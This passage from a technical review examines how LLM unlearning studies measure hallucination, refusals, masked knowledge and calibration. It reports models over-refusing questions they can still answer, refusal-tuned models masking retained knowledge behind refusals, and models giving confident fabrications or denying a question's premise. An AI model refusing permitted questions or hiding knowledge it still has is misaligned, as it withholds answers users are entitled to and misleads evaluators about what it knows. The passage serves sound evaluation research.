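It's safer to compare the fall in R between models that forgot about equally, which doesn't require the ratio. Forgetting was between 0.499 and 0.535 in four of the Mistral models. In these, R fell by 0.047 after GA and 0.055 after refusal tuning, but by 0.253 after AltPO and 0.484 after the DPO form of counterfactual tuning. On Llama-3, NPO and the DPO form of counterfactual tuning also caused similar amounts of forgetting, but R fell by 0.046 after NPO and 0.259 after counterfactual tuning. These comparisons are the study's best evidence that counterfactual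 tuning makes models state more falsehoods on unrelated questions.

### How refusals can pass for honesty

Ye and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 refused too much after refusal tuning and that HaluEval's criteria gave it a higher score for this. They don't believe that the tuning made the model more honest.

That would happen under any rule that counts only false statements. Valjakka and colleagues define a factual hallucination as a contradiction of the reference answer or a specific claim that is untrue, and "I don't know" is neither. *HalluScore* (2026), another hallucination benchmark, explicitly classes "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination. A later benchmark, HaluEval 2.0, does test what models write. According to *HalluLens* (2025), one of its scores is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated statement, and a plain refusal contains none.

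Other scoring rules penalize refusals. *DECK* (2026) also uses HaluEval's questions, but counts a response as correct only if it contains the reference answer, so a refusal scores the same as a false answer. *TruthFlow* scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, and "I have no comment" can pass on truthfulness but fails on informativeness.

Suppose Llama-3 answers 1,000 requests before unlearning, and 708 of the answers are free of hallucinations. Refusal tuning leaves its knowledge unchanged but makes it refuse a random half of the requests, while it answers the others exactly as before. The result is 354 answers without hallucinations, 146 with them, and 500 refusals. R rises from 0.708 to 0.854, very close to the published 0.851, if refusals count as free of hallucinations, but falls to 0.354 if they count as failures.

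By the same reasoning, the model would have to refuse about 72% of the requests to score 0.918 after the DPO form. These rates are high for requests unrelated to the forgotten person. A rough estimate from the retained questions is somewhat lower. Plain refusal tuning lowered accuracy on those questions by 0.18, mainly on question-and-answer items, which make up 49% of the set. If refusals on those items caused the entire loss, the model refused about 40% of them.

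Refusals may therefore not explain the whole rise in R. Shorter answers could explain some of it, because they contain fewer claims that could be false. Refusal tuning probably made Llama-3's answers shorter in RWKU's original experiments.

A count of refusals would show whether the answers the model gave became more truthful. After plain refusal tuning, 14.9% of all Llama-3 responses contained hallucinations. The table shows what share of the answers given would contain hallucinations at three refusal rates, if refusals count as free of hallucinations.

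| Share of requests refused | Share of actual answers with hallucinations | Compared with 29.2% before unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6% | better |
| 49% | 29.2% | unchanged |
| 70% | 49.7% | worse |

The published score is compatible with all three. A low hallucination rate and a high refusal rate can occur together. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, cites an example from *HalluLens*. In one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

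Refusal tuning lowered R on Mistral rather than raising it, from 0.819 to 0.764 with the plain form and to 0.715 with the DPO form. The plain form also reduced Mistral's accuracy on retained questions from 0.825 to 0.574, a larger drop than on Llama-3, so it did affect questions outside the forget set. Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two models.

If refusals count as free of hallucinations on Mistral too, its actual answers must have become less truthful. Before unlearning, 18.1% of its answers contained hallucinations. After plain refusal tuning, the figure would be 23.6% if the model refused nothing, and 39% if it refused 40% of the requests. So refusal tuning may also lead a model to state more falsehoods, and the refusals may have hidden this on Llama-3. Alternatively, the scoring may have treated Mistral's refusals as hallucinations, perhaps because Mistral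 worded them differently. Reading a sample of the responses would show which explanation is right.

### A definition that includes refusals and forgetting

Ye and colleagues define hallucination spillover formally, for questions outside the forgotten subject:

P(answer ≠ right answer) after unlearning > P(answer ≠ right answer) before unlearning

A refusal is not the right answer, so a model that over-refuses meets this definition even if it never states a falsehood. A model that writes gibberish also meets it. If Llama-3 did refuse half of the requests after refusal tuning, then under this formula it showed hallucination spillover even though its non-hallucination rate improved.

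Ye and colleagues describe spillover as a greater tendency to fabricate, distinct from ordinary forgetting, but neither the formula nor R can separate the two. A model that has lost many facts but still answers every question will state more falsehoods even if its tendency to fabricate hasn't changed. The counterfactually tuned models had lost a great deal of knowledge. After the DPO form of this tuning, Llama-3's accuracy on retained questions fell from 0.921 to 0.410. Lost knowledge could therefore explain at least part of the fall in R.

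There is some evidence that a general loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain the fall in R. On Mistral, GA and CFT reduced accuracy on retained questions by almost the same amount (0.241 and 0.235), but R fell more than twice as far after CFT (0.113 against 0.047). A learned tendency to fabricate would produce this difference. However, this is one pair of training runs, and the retained questions concern the neighbors of famous people, so equal losses on them don't guarantee equal losses on HaluEval's general requests.

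A stricter test would use only unrelated questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, and sort its new answers into right answers, false answers, refusals and gibberish. It would also ask the same questions as multiple choice. A model that picks the right answer from a list but writes a false one without options still has the knowledge, so it has probably learned to fabricate.

### TruthfulQA scores near 0.51

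Ye and colleagues do report scores from tests with listed answers, but for a different set of models. They trained Llama-3 on six mixes of invented passages. The share of passages that had been checked for contradictions ranged from none to all. The resulting models all scored between 0.503 and 0.513 on TruthfulQA.

Without a score for the untreated model, these figures show only that contradictions in the training data made little difference to TruthfulQA scores, not whether counterfactual tuning itself changed them. Jin and colleagues report about 37% for untreated Llama-3, but that score isn't comparable because it comes from the MC1 version. Ye and colleagues used MC2, which divides the total probability of the true answers by the total probability of all the listed answers.

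Without unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an MC2 score of 50.75% in *TruthFlow*, on half of the questions, and 51.7% in *FocalPO* (2025), a paper on preference training. Counterfactual tuning therefore probably had little effect on TruthfulQA in these experiments, although differences in prompts could hide a change of a few points. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam, also suggest little effect. The six mixes scored between 0.623 and 0.634, and the untreated model scored 0.657 in *FocalPO*.

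The contrast with HaluEval is large. CFT nearly halved R on Llama-3, while similarly trained models still ranked listed answers about as well as the original. The models may keep their knowledge but write falsehoods, or the ranking test may miss the damage, as TruthfulQA did in RWKU's experiments.

Ye and colleagues give no HaluEval scores for the six mixes and no TruthfulQA scores for the seven methods, so we can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. The CFT model in the main comparison also isn't one of the six. Its accuracy on forgotten questions was 0.624, while the mix made up entirely of unchecked passages gave 0.488. Because of the missing scores, we don't know whether removing the contradictions from the invented passages would reduce fabrication as well as improve forgetting.

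## Counting refusals, and checking that they are real

Ye and colleagues' HaluEval scores leave it unclear whether refusal tuning made Llama-3 more truthful or just made it answer less. An abstention rate would settle this:

abstention rate = questions the model declines or says it can't answer ÷ all questions asked

A high refusal rate on retained questions means that the model over-refuses. The goal of honest unlearning is a high rate on forgotten questions, but only if the model has really lost the knowledge. Gu and colleagues, who proposed that standard, count refusals on forgotten questions and then check whether they are genuine. They test nine unlearning methods, mostly on the open chat model Zephyr-7B, with questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology.

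### Prompts and phrase matching

To count refusals, Gu and colleagues take about 1,200 of these questions and have the model write its own answers. They use two prompts. One tells the model only that it is a helpful assistant. The other adds, "If you don't know the answer or are not confident, please refuse to answer."

A program then labels each answer. It looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", words such as "sorry", "unknown" and "unclear", and sentences that begin with "No." Any match counts as a refusal.

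Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can count a correct answer as a refusal. For example, a model that correctly says the cause of a disease is unknown has used one of the listed words without refusing. Phrase matching may also miss refusals that are worded unexpectedly. For example, *Unlearning That Lasts* trains a model to answer "No idea", but that exact phrase never appeared in the answers to retained questions, so a search for it would have missed every refusal among them.

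Gu and colleagues checked their program against the labels of another model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 4,000 answers from four unlearning methods. Of the answers the program flagged, 87.6% were refusals (its precision). It found 90.6% of all refusals (its recall) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers (its false positive rate). The rate it reports is therefore, on average:

measured rate = 0.906 · true rate + 0.023 · (1 − true rate)

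A model that never refused would get a measured rate of 2.3%. The original Zephyr has a measured rate of 1.85% and the RMU model 1.36%, so both figures lie within the program's error. They don't show that either model ever refuses, or that RMU makes refusals rarer. (The false positive rate must also vary between models, since the RMU model's total is already below 2.3%.)

The 87.6% precision doesn't apply to such low rates either. Together, the three error figures imply that about 15% of the checked answers were refusals. If only 2% of a model's answers were refusals, the program would flag about 4% of all answers, and more than half of those would be false alarms.

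High measured rates are much more reliable than low ones. A measured rate of 63.41% corresponds to a true rate of about 69%, and 60.86% to about 66%. But a gap this small between two methods is meaningful only if the program makes the same errors on both.

A phrase list can count too few admissions of ignorance in one test and too many in another, so no single correction would fix both figures. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, studied models that learn new facts and then stop admitting ignorance about other things. They measured admissions of ignorance with both a phrase list and human judges. After a training method called CLoRA taught Qwen2.5-7B recent news, the phrase list gave a rate of 8.9% and the judges 26.7%. When the same method taught it TOFU's invented authors, the phrase list gave 35.1% and the judges 24.6%.

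A judge model usually makes fewer mistakes than fixed rules. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested both on 240 randomly chosen answers that people had labeled as correct, wrong or abstaining. A language model matched the human labels on 97.1% of the answers, compared with 83.8% for the rules. The rules looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and checked other answers against a list.

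### Denying the premise

Some answers sound like refusals but are false claims. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, asked 27 models about things added to the video game Minecraft after a cutoff date. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. A model that hasn't heard of this armor should say that it lacks the information. One model instead replied that the game has no such item, so the armor would give no protection.

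Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it separately from admitting ignorance. When models answered without looking anything up, turning on their thinking mode significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in 8 of 13 models, and premise denials mostly replaced them. This finding changes if both count as abstentions.

Unlearned models make such denials too. In the RWKU experiments, the model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) denied that Yahoo! ever bought Broadcast.com. If the model had begun this false denial with "No.", Gu and colleagues' program would have counted it as a refusal.

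Judge models can separate the two fairly well. Thakur and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 answers. Most of the disagreements were over answers in which an admission of ignorance was followed by a denial of the premise.

### How the prompt changes the rate

Inviting a model to refuse can affect its refusal rate more than its knowledge does. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a set of trivia questions and told them how sure they should be before answering. When required to be 75% sure, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%.

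These abstentions had little to do with certainty. With the line in place, raising the required certainty from 50 to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. The models also declined many questions they could answer. When Moon forbade abstention, they got between 35 and 61% right, so on average they must have declined at least a quarter of all questions despite being able to answer them.

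Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a similar effect with listed options. They gave three commercial models logic puzzles that all had definite answers, first with the options "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" added. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it nearly as often. One model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

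Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which they take as proof that the abstentions came from bias rather than inability. This is only partly convincing, because guessing between two options would get about 50% right. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 66% means they knew about a third of the answers, and "Unknown" may have been a fair reply to the rest.

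The effect also depends on the type of question. On ordinary four-option questions, the same models chose an added "Unknown" option at most 7.4% of the time.

None of these models had gone through unlearning, but the results affect how to read an unlearning test. A refusal rate measured with a prompt that invites refusals probably overstates how often the model will refuse a user who simply asks a question. On retained questions, the invitation may cause refusals that a tester blames on unlearning. Testing the original model with the same prompt solves this, because only the difference between the two rates can come from unlearning. Gu and colleagues' main table gives one refusal rate per method without identifying the prompt used. They do report that models trained with suppression methods or feature randomization rarely refused even with the invitation.

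### ReVa and asking a second time

Gu and colleagues also devised a method, ReVa, to make models admit ignorance. It builds on RMU but replaces RMU's random vector with one that represents refusal:

1. Take a model that has already gone through RMU and ask it 20 questions nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular private person has. Instruct it to admit that it doesn't know.
2. Record its activations just before it starts to answer, and average them over the 20 questions.
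3. Train the model briefly so that forget-set text produces activations close to this average, while other text keeps its original activations.

ReVa had almost no effect on a model that hadn't gone through RMU first. The refusal rate stayed between 1.69% and 2.67%, again within the program's error, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at the original level.

To test whether refusals last, Gu and colleagues ask a second question after each one: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model may reply only "Yes" or "No". The two-turn refusal rate is the first-turn rate multiplied by the share of refusals the model stands by. The table shows the results for Zephyr; BLUR is a variant of RMU.

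| Model | Refusals, first turn | Refusals, after second turn | Share that held | Agreement Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% | 87.88% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% | 89.63% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% | 89.02% |
| RMU + refusal tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% | 83.00% |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% | 91.00% |
| BLUR + ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% | 95.40% |

Refusal tuning and ReVa look equally good after one turn, but the refusal-tuned model maintains far fewer of its refusals than ReVa after the second question. The shares for the original model and RMU mean little because each is based on about 20 flagged answers, many of which may not be refusals.

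The follow-up question is a weak test of sincerity. "Yes" counts as consistent, so a model that tends to agree with the user will pass whether or not it knows the answer. Gu and colleagues want to catch models that refuse at first and then reveal or invent an answer, but a reply of "Yes" or "No" can't contain one. "No" is also ambiguous, since it could mean "No, I'm not sure" or "No, I don't know". The scoring rule also accepts any reply that the phrase-matching program flags as a refusal, and the program flags "No." when it stands alone. As written, the rule could therefore count both permitted replies as consistent. Some replies must have failed, because the rates fell, but the scores don't show what those replies were.

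The Agreement Rate in the last column has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues use it to measure honesty on knowledge the model should keep. They have the model answer an everyday question, then ask it whether its answer was reasonable, again allowing only "Yes" or "No". The score is the share of "Yes" replies, so a model gets the same credit for endorsing a false answer as for endorsing a right one. In their second set of experiments, on Llama-3-8B, the original model answered 1,720 general-knowledge questions correctly and had an Agreement Rate of 86.2%. After unlearning with gradient difference, it answered only 505 correctly, but its Agreement Rate was still 83.6%.

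A general tendency to say "Yes" would raise both scores. The three models in the table that refuse often rank in the same order on Agreement Rate and on how many of their refusals they confirm. Three models are too few to show that this tendency is the cause. A tester could check by also asking the opposite question, "Do you actually know the answer?", which a consistent model would answer with "No".

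In a longer test of ReVa with a better follow-up, Gu and colleagues continued the conversation for five rounds and rephrased the question naturally each time. The refusal rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and finally 25.49%, about 40% of its starting value. The model probably made up most of the answers it gave instead, because a ReVa model does little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the same material. A user who kept asking would then get confident false answers after an initial refusal.

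### Multiple-choice accuracy and masked knowledge

A model can refuse consistently and still have the knowledge. To check for this, Gu and colleagues compare a model's refusal rate with its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The test takes the most probable of four options as the model's answer, so the model can't refuse, and guessing would give 25% accuracy. High accuracy together with many refusals indicates that the model is masking its knowledge.

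The next table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. "Refusal tuning" is the improved version by Yuan and colleagues, SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and SAM is a training technique meant to stop a model from relearning what it has unlearned. The last two columns come from a test with a fifth option.

| Model | Accuracy, four options | Refusals, open questions | Picks "I don't know" | Picks irrelevant sentence |
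|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.09% | 5.92% | 12.14% | 2.36% |
| Refusal tuning | 70.70% | 15.01% | 9.77% | 1.86% |
| Gradient difference | 27.81% | 0.21% | 0.90% | 0.82% |
| NPO | 27.65% | 0.21% | 71.01% | 71.12% |
| SimNPO | 28.44% | 0.00% | 57.17% | 57.23% |
| NPO + SAM | 26.39% | 0.00% | 57.14% | 57.14% |

Refusal tuning more than doubled the refusal rate but left accuracy almost unchanged. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, an accuracy of 70.70% means it still knows about 61% of the answers, the same as before. The extra refusals therefore don't reflect lost knowledge. On Zephyr, applying ReVa after RMU gave an accuracy of 30.56%. By the same estimate, that model knows about 7% of the answers, so most of its refusals were probably justified.

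Low accuracy is less conclusive than high accuracy, because a damaged model may be unable to use the answer format, and knowledge can survive in a form that the questions don't elicit. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model, for example, still connected the Challenger facts to the disaster.

A model may refuse multiple-choice questions if the test lets it write its reply. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, which tested models that read both images and text. They taught the models about invented people with photographs, then tried to make them forget some of these people. One method, steering, pushes the model's activations toward refusal while it answers. Steering seemed to work when the model could refuse. When they ruled out refusals and made the model choose an option, it gave the answer it was supposed to have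 forgotten 45.83% of the time, compared with 61.67% for the original model in the ordinary test.

Chen and colleagues' own method, FASD, trains the model to refuse and also lowers the probability of the forgotten names and facts. Its accuracy was 5.00% when the model could refuse and 15.83% when it couldn't. The second figure is below the 25% expected from guessing, which can still reveal knowledge: if a model reliably avoids the right answer, someone who knows this can rule out the option it picks and guess among the rest. Chen and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy only to 28.07%. Always taking the option the model ranks at the same position would give at most 30.0%, which is not significantly above chance. When they removed the part of FASD that lowers the probability of the answers, the model still refused well, as rated by a judge model, but its accuracy when it couldn't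 refuse rose to 50.00%, so that version only masked its knowledge.

### Swapping the "I don't know" option

Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, to the multiple-choice questions. After NPO, Llama-3 chose it 71% of the time. The model chose E just as often when they replaced the text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California", so its choice of "I don't know" wasn't evidence that it was admitting ignorance. The original model's choices did depend on meaning, since it picked "I don't know" five times as often as the irrelevant sentence.

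The scores for NPO with SAM show what probably happened. Gu and colleagues list seven prompt formats, and the model's rate for both options is 57.14%, which is exactly 4/7. The standard deviation across formats is 49.49%, exactly what one gets from four rates of 100% and three of 0%. Four of the formats label the options with capital letters, while the others use small letters or words such as "alpha". So the model apparently answered "E" every time that letter was available, whatever the option said. (Its first-token probabilities, a measure of confidence, also suggest a fixed preference of this kind.)

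Shuffling the options confirms that position matters. When the order is random, a model that always picks the last option will pick "I don't know" about 20% of the time. In this shuffled test, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. Both are close to 20%, and with about 1,200 questions the difference between them is only about one standard error. The original model still picked "I don't know" more often than the irrelevant sentence, 9.87% to 3.69%.

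Without shuffling, the swap could mislead a tester. The models that Ling and colleagues tested used a random word to express uncertainty, so a model that picks the sentence about California may also be expressing uncertainty. Ling and colleagues found that moving "Unknown" to another position changed abstention by at most 4.1 points. An abstention rate that depends heavily on position is therefore a sign of damage, not normal behavior for a language model.

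ReVa does poorly on this test because its refusals of open questions mostly don't carry over to multiple-choice ones. In the layer-by-layer results, the best ReVa model refused 60.86% of the open questions. On the multiple-choice questions, it picked "I don't know" only 3.18% of the time (7.18% in the main table, also low) and the irrelevant sentence 3.50% of the time. It usually chose one of the four substantive answers, with an accuracy not far above chance.

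### Refusals on retained questions

So far, the refusals have mostly been responses to questions about material the model was meant to forget, where many researchers welcome them. For example, *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats refusal as the expected result of unlearning and reports a refusal rate of 92.72% for the DF-MCQ method. A model that refuses nearly every question could also produce that figure, so detecting unwarranted refusals requires testing the model on questions it should still answer.

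Gu and colleagues test retained knowledge by counting correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The RMU version of Zephyr got 1,597 right before additional refusal tuning and 1,512 after, a drop of 85. Refusals may account for the whole drop, or the model may have given false answers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that lost knowledge, trouble following instructions and excessive refusals all lower this count. NPO, gradient difference and two related methods each scored 53. These models also completely failed the instruction-following test, so they were probably writing gibberish that matched a few answers by chance.

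A direct measure uses only questions that the model could answer before unlearning:

unwarranted refusal rate = questions answered correctly before and refused after ÷ questions answered correctly before

Even this rate includes questions that the model honestly declines because it has accidentally lost the answers. A forced-choice test on the same questions would separate these from the questions it could still answer.

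Few unlearning studies report refusals on retained questions. Chen and colleagues do, but they count refusals on all retained questions, including those the model couldn't answer before unlearning. With the full version of FASD, the model refused 1.16% of the retained questions. When they left out the training on retained data, it refused 100%, and its multiple-choice accuracy on retained questions fell to 2.24%. That version had the best scores for forgetting and refusal quality, so it would have ranked first in a test limited to forgotten questions.

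Their results also show how a refusal count can explain a loss of accuracy, since accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on retained questions was 59.79%. The version of FASD that only masks knowledge lowered it to 49.18%, but the model refused just 0.53% of retained questions. If both figures cover the same kind of question, almost all of the loss must come from wrong answers.

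*ICCU* (2026) tests a filter that refuses questions matching its rules. The filter refused more than 93% of the questions in each of three sets on hazardous subjects and fewer than 4% of those in MMLU, the broad exam. Together, these rates show that the refusals are selective, although the filter may still refuse some harmless questions. They don't show that the model has unlearned anything, because a filter can block an answer that the model could still produce.

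The rate also depends on whether a tester counts answers or questions. In the ten-wording test in *Unlearning That Lasts*, 4.2% of the answers were refusals or broken refusals, but 11.8% of the 400 questions, about 47, received at least one. The model gave such a response to three or four of the ten wordings of those questions on average, so a user could often get an answer by rephrasing. A test with a single wording would miss many of the affected questions and make others look as if the model always refused them.

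## Calibration error and other measures of confidence

False answers do more harm when a model gives them with high confidence, so some researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the two match, for example if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of 10 percentage points each. The tester then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a paper on correcting overconfident language models, gives the standard formula:

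ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.15, so ECE is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.15 = 0.12.

This model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE treats both errors alike. Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence normally shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall, but here both are 78%, so the difference is zero. A tester looking for confident falsehoods should therefore check the high-confidence bins separately.

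### Three sources of confidence

The confidence in this formula can come from option probabilities, sequence probabilities or a percentage that the model states.

Option probabilities require a multiple-choice question. The tester reads the probability of each option's letter and usually rescales the values to add up to 1. The rescaled values can mislead after unlearning, because the model may no longer be likely to write any of the letters. If A to D together have a probability of 0.1%, and A alone has 0.08%, the rescaled confidence in A is 80%, although the model would almost certainly write something else. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) checks for this by comparing models' scores for the four options with the scores of their most likely tokens.

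A sequence probability is the probability of the model's whole answer, usually corrected for length as in TOFU. It works for open questions, but it mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in the wording. For example, a model may assign a high total probability to Paris but divide it among many sentences that name Paris. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* describes a version of ECE that avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning and using each group's frequency as the confidence.

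The third source, the model's written statement of how sure it is, is closest to what a user sees. However, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked models to state their confidence as a number and found the replies inaccurate, so they used option probabilities instead. Unlearning may also affect the sources differently. For example, refusal tuning could lower the stated percentages but leave the option probabilities unchanged.

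### Five models and 100 retained questions

The table compares five imagined models on 100 retained questions. The first three answer with 80% confidence when they don't refuse. The fourth is always 50% confident. The fifth is 90% confident on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 10% confident on the other 50, of which it gets 5 right.

| Model | Answers given | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
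|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Over-refusing | 60 | 48 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Fabricating | 100 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Always 50% confident | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 10% confident | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

ECE detects the fabricating model because its confidence stayed at 80% while its accuracy fell to 50%. ECE misses the over-refusing model, which gives 32 fewer right answers than before but is still right on 80% of the questions it answers.

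This assumes that the tester leaves refusals out. If the tester instead counts them as wrong answers and uses sequence probabilities as confidence, the over-refusing model would seem more overconfident than the fabricating one. It may write "I don't know" with a probability of 99%, so its 40 refusals would count as wrong answers given with near certainty, and ECE would be about 0.40. An ECE after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester explains how they handled refusals.

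The fourth model has a perfect ECE but is of little use, because its confidence gives no hint about which half of its answers to trust. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better:

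Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Neither measure detects refusals, since both also cover only the answers given. A tester can include refusals by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered. The original model answers every question with 80% accuracy, and the fabricating model answers every question with 50% accuracy. The over-refusing model answers only 60% of the questions, so its curve stops there.

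The plot also shows whether refusals are well chosen. If the original model refused exactly the 20 questions it would get wrong, its curve would end at 80% of questions answered and 100% accuracy. For models that never refuse, the tester can draw the curve by removing the least confident answers first. The fifth model is right on 90% of the more confident half of its answers, so a user who ignored the other half could rely fairly well on the rest.

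### Sharply peaked predictions after suppression

Gu and colleagues measured confidence without ECE. For each multiple-choice question on hazardous biology, they calculated the entropy of the model's first token:

entropy = −sum over all tokens of p · log p

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Models trained with gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) had extremely low entropy. They often gave very high scores to a few rare or irrelevant tokens.

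This is overconfidence about the next token, which may not be an answer. Confidence can be compared with accuracy only when the token is an answer, such as a multiple-choice letter. The gap can then be large. A model that puts 99% probability on one letter and is right 27% of the time has an ECE of 0.72.

The models with peaked predictions also lost general ability. Zephyr's score on the broad exam MMLU fell from 58.5 to 43.7 after NPO and to 42.6 after gradient difference, but only to 57.5 after the feature-randomization method RMU. These lower scores make overconfidence on retained questions plausible, but Gu and colleagues measured entropy only on questions from the forgotten subject.

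Gu and colleagues blame GA's lack of a stopping point, because a model can keep making the right token less probable by raising the scores of unrelated ones. They write that NPO's loss also grows without limit, but the formula they print doesn't support this:

NPO loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting. As r approaches zero, the loss also approaches zero, and the push to lower the probability further fades, but slowly. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the push still has 18% of its initial strength when the answer has become ten billion times less probable. NPO can therefore produce extreme predictions even though its loss cannot fall below zero.

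*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's predictions on made-up facts, which it can't have learned, with its predictions on 50 real ones. Entropy separated the two groups better than the probability of the top token did (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.94 against 1.51). This supports treating high entropy as a sign that a model never learned a fact, whereas suppression lowered entropy in the models of Gu and colleagues.

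High entropy doesn't make a model express uncertainty, though. ME+GD, one of the methods Gu and colleagues tested, trains a model for maximum entropy on the forgotten texts, but the resulting model refused only 3.58% of the open questions. A model can have high entropy at every token and still write a specific answer, because it has to choose some token at each step.

### Confidence in tests of forgetting

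Wei and colleagues use confidence to test whether someone could still infer a removed fact from related ones:

1. Turn each related fact into a question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and read the probabilities of the options.
2. Correct these probabilities for overconfidence.
3. Keep a fact if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between two options.
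4. Give the kept facts and their confidence levels to a judge model, which rates from 0 to 5 how surely the removed fact follows from them.

The score for forgetting is the drop in this rating after unlearning. One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The entropy for this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so the model went from about 96% sure of one option to at most 72%. But the model was still about 90% sure that the firm is known for the company Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the removed fact from these two.

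The correction in the second step is called temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

probability of an option = exp(z / T) ÷ sum of exp(z / T) over all options

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At 1.6, for example, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 86% to 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Wei and colleagues chose the temperature using 370 true and 370 false facts. They calculated ECE separately for "Yes" and "No" answers, which left out "Unknown" answers, just as the table above leaves out refusals.

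Wei and colleagues also ask about 2,000 nearby facts that the model should keep, and report the share of answers that stay the same. In one GA experiment with Llama-3-8B, only 26% did, although the MMLU score was unchanged at 63.3%. This measure treats a change from "Yes" to "No" the same as a change to "Unknown". Reporting the two kinds of change separately would show how much of the damage was false answers and how much was "Unknown" answers, without any new experiments.

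Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use a similar test with facts from the Harry Potter novels and four answer options plus "Unknown". They, too, first recalibrated the models, using temperature scaling. On 200 facts they had not used to choose the temperature, this cut the ECE of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062 but barely changed that of Gemma4-31B, from 0.077 to 0.075.

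With 20 answers in each of ten bins and an accuracy near 80%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The remaining error of 0.062 may therefore be mostly noise, and a small rise in ECE after unlearning would be hard to detect with 200 questions.

Both studies checked calibration on the original models. A temperature that suits a model before unlearning may not suit it afterwards, especially if unlearning sharpens its predictions. Some results from Wang and colleagues suggest that it can. They measure how much a model's confidence falls in the facts that support a removed fact. When they trained Qwen with LoRA to forget only the removed facts, this score was negative for three of five suppression methods, down to −0.643, meaning that the model had become more confident in many supporting facts. The score counts confidence only where the answers stayed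 right, so the increase need not be overconfidence, but it shows that unlearning can change confidence in facts well outside the forget set.

### Unlearning to create uncertainty

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) make models uncertain on purpose to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model's answer is right. A probe can't learn to recognize uncertainty from questions that the model always gets right, and new hard questions are expensive to write. So they use GA to make a copy of the model unlearn easy science questions, train the probe on the copy, and use the probe on the original model.

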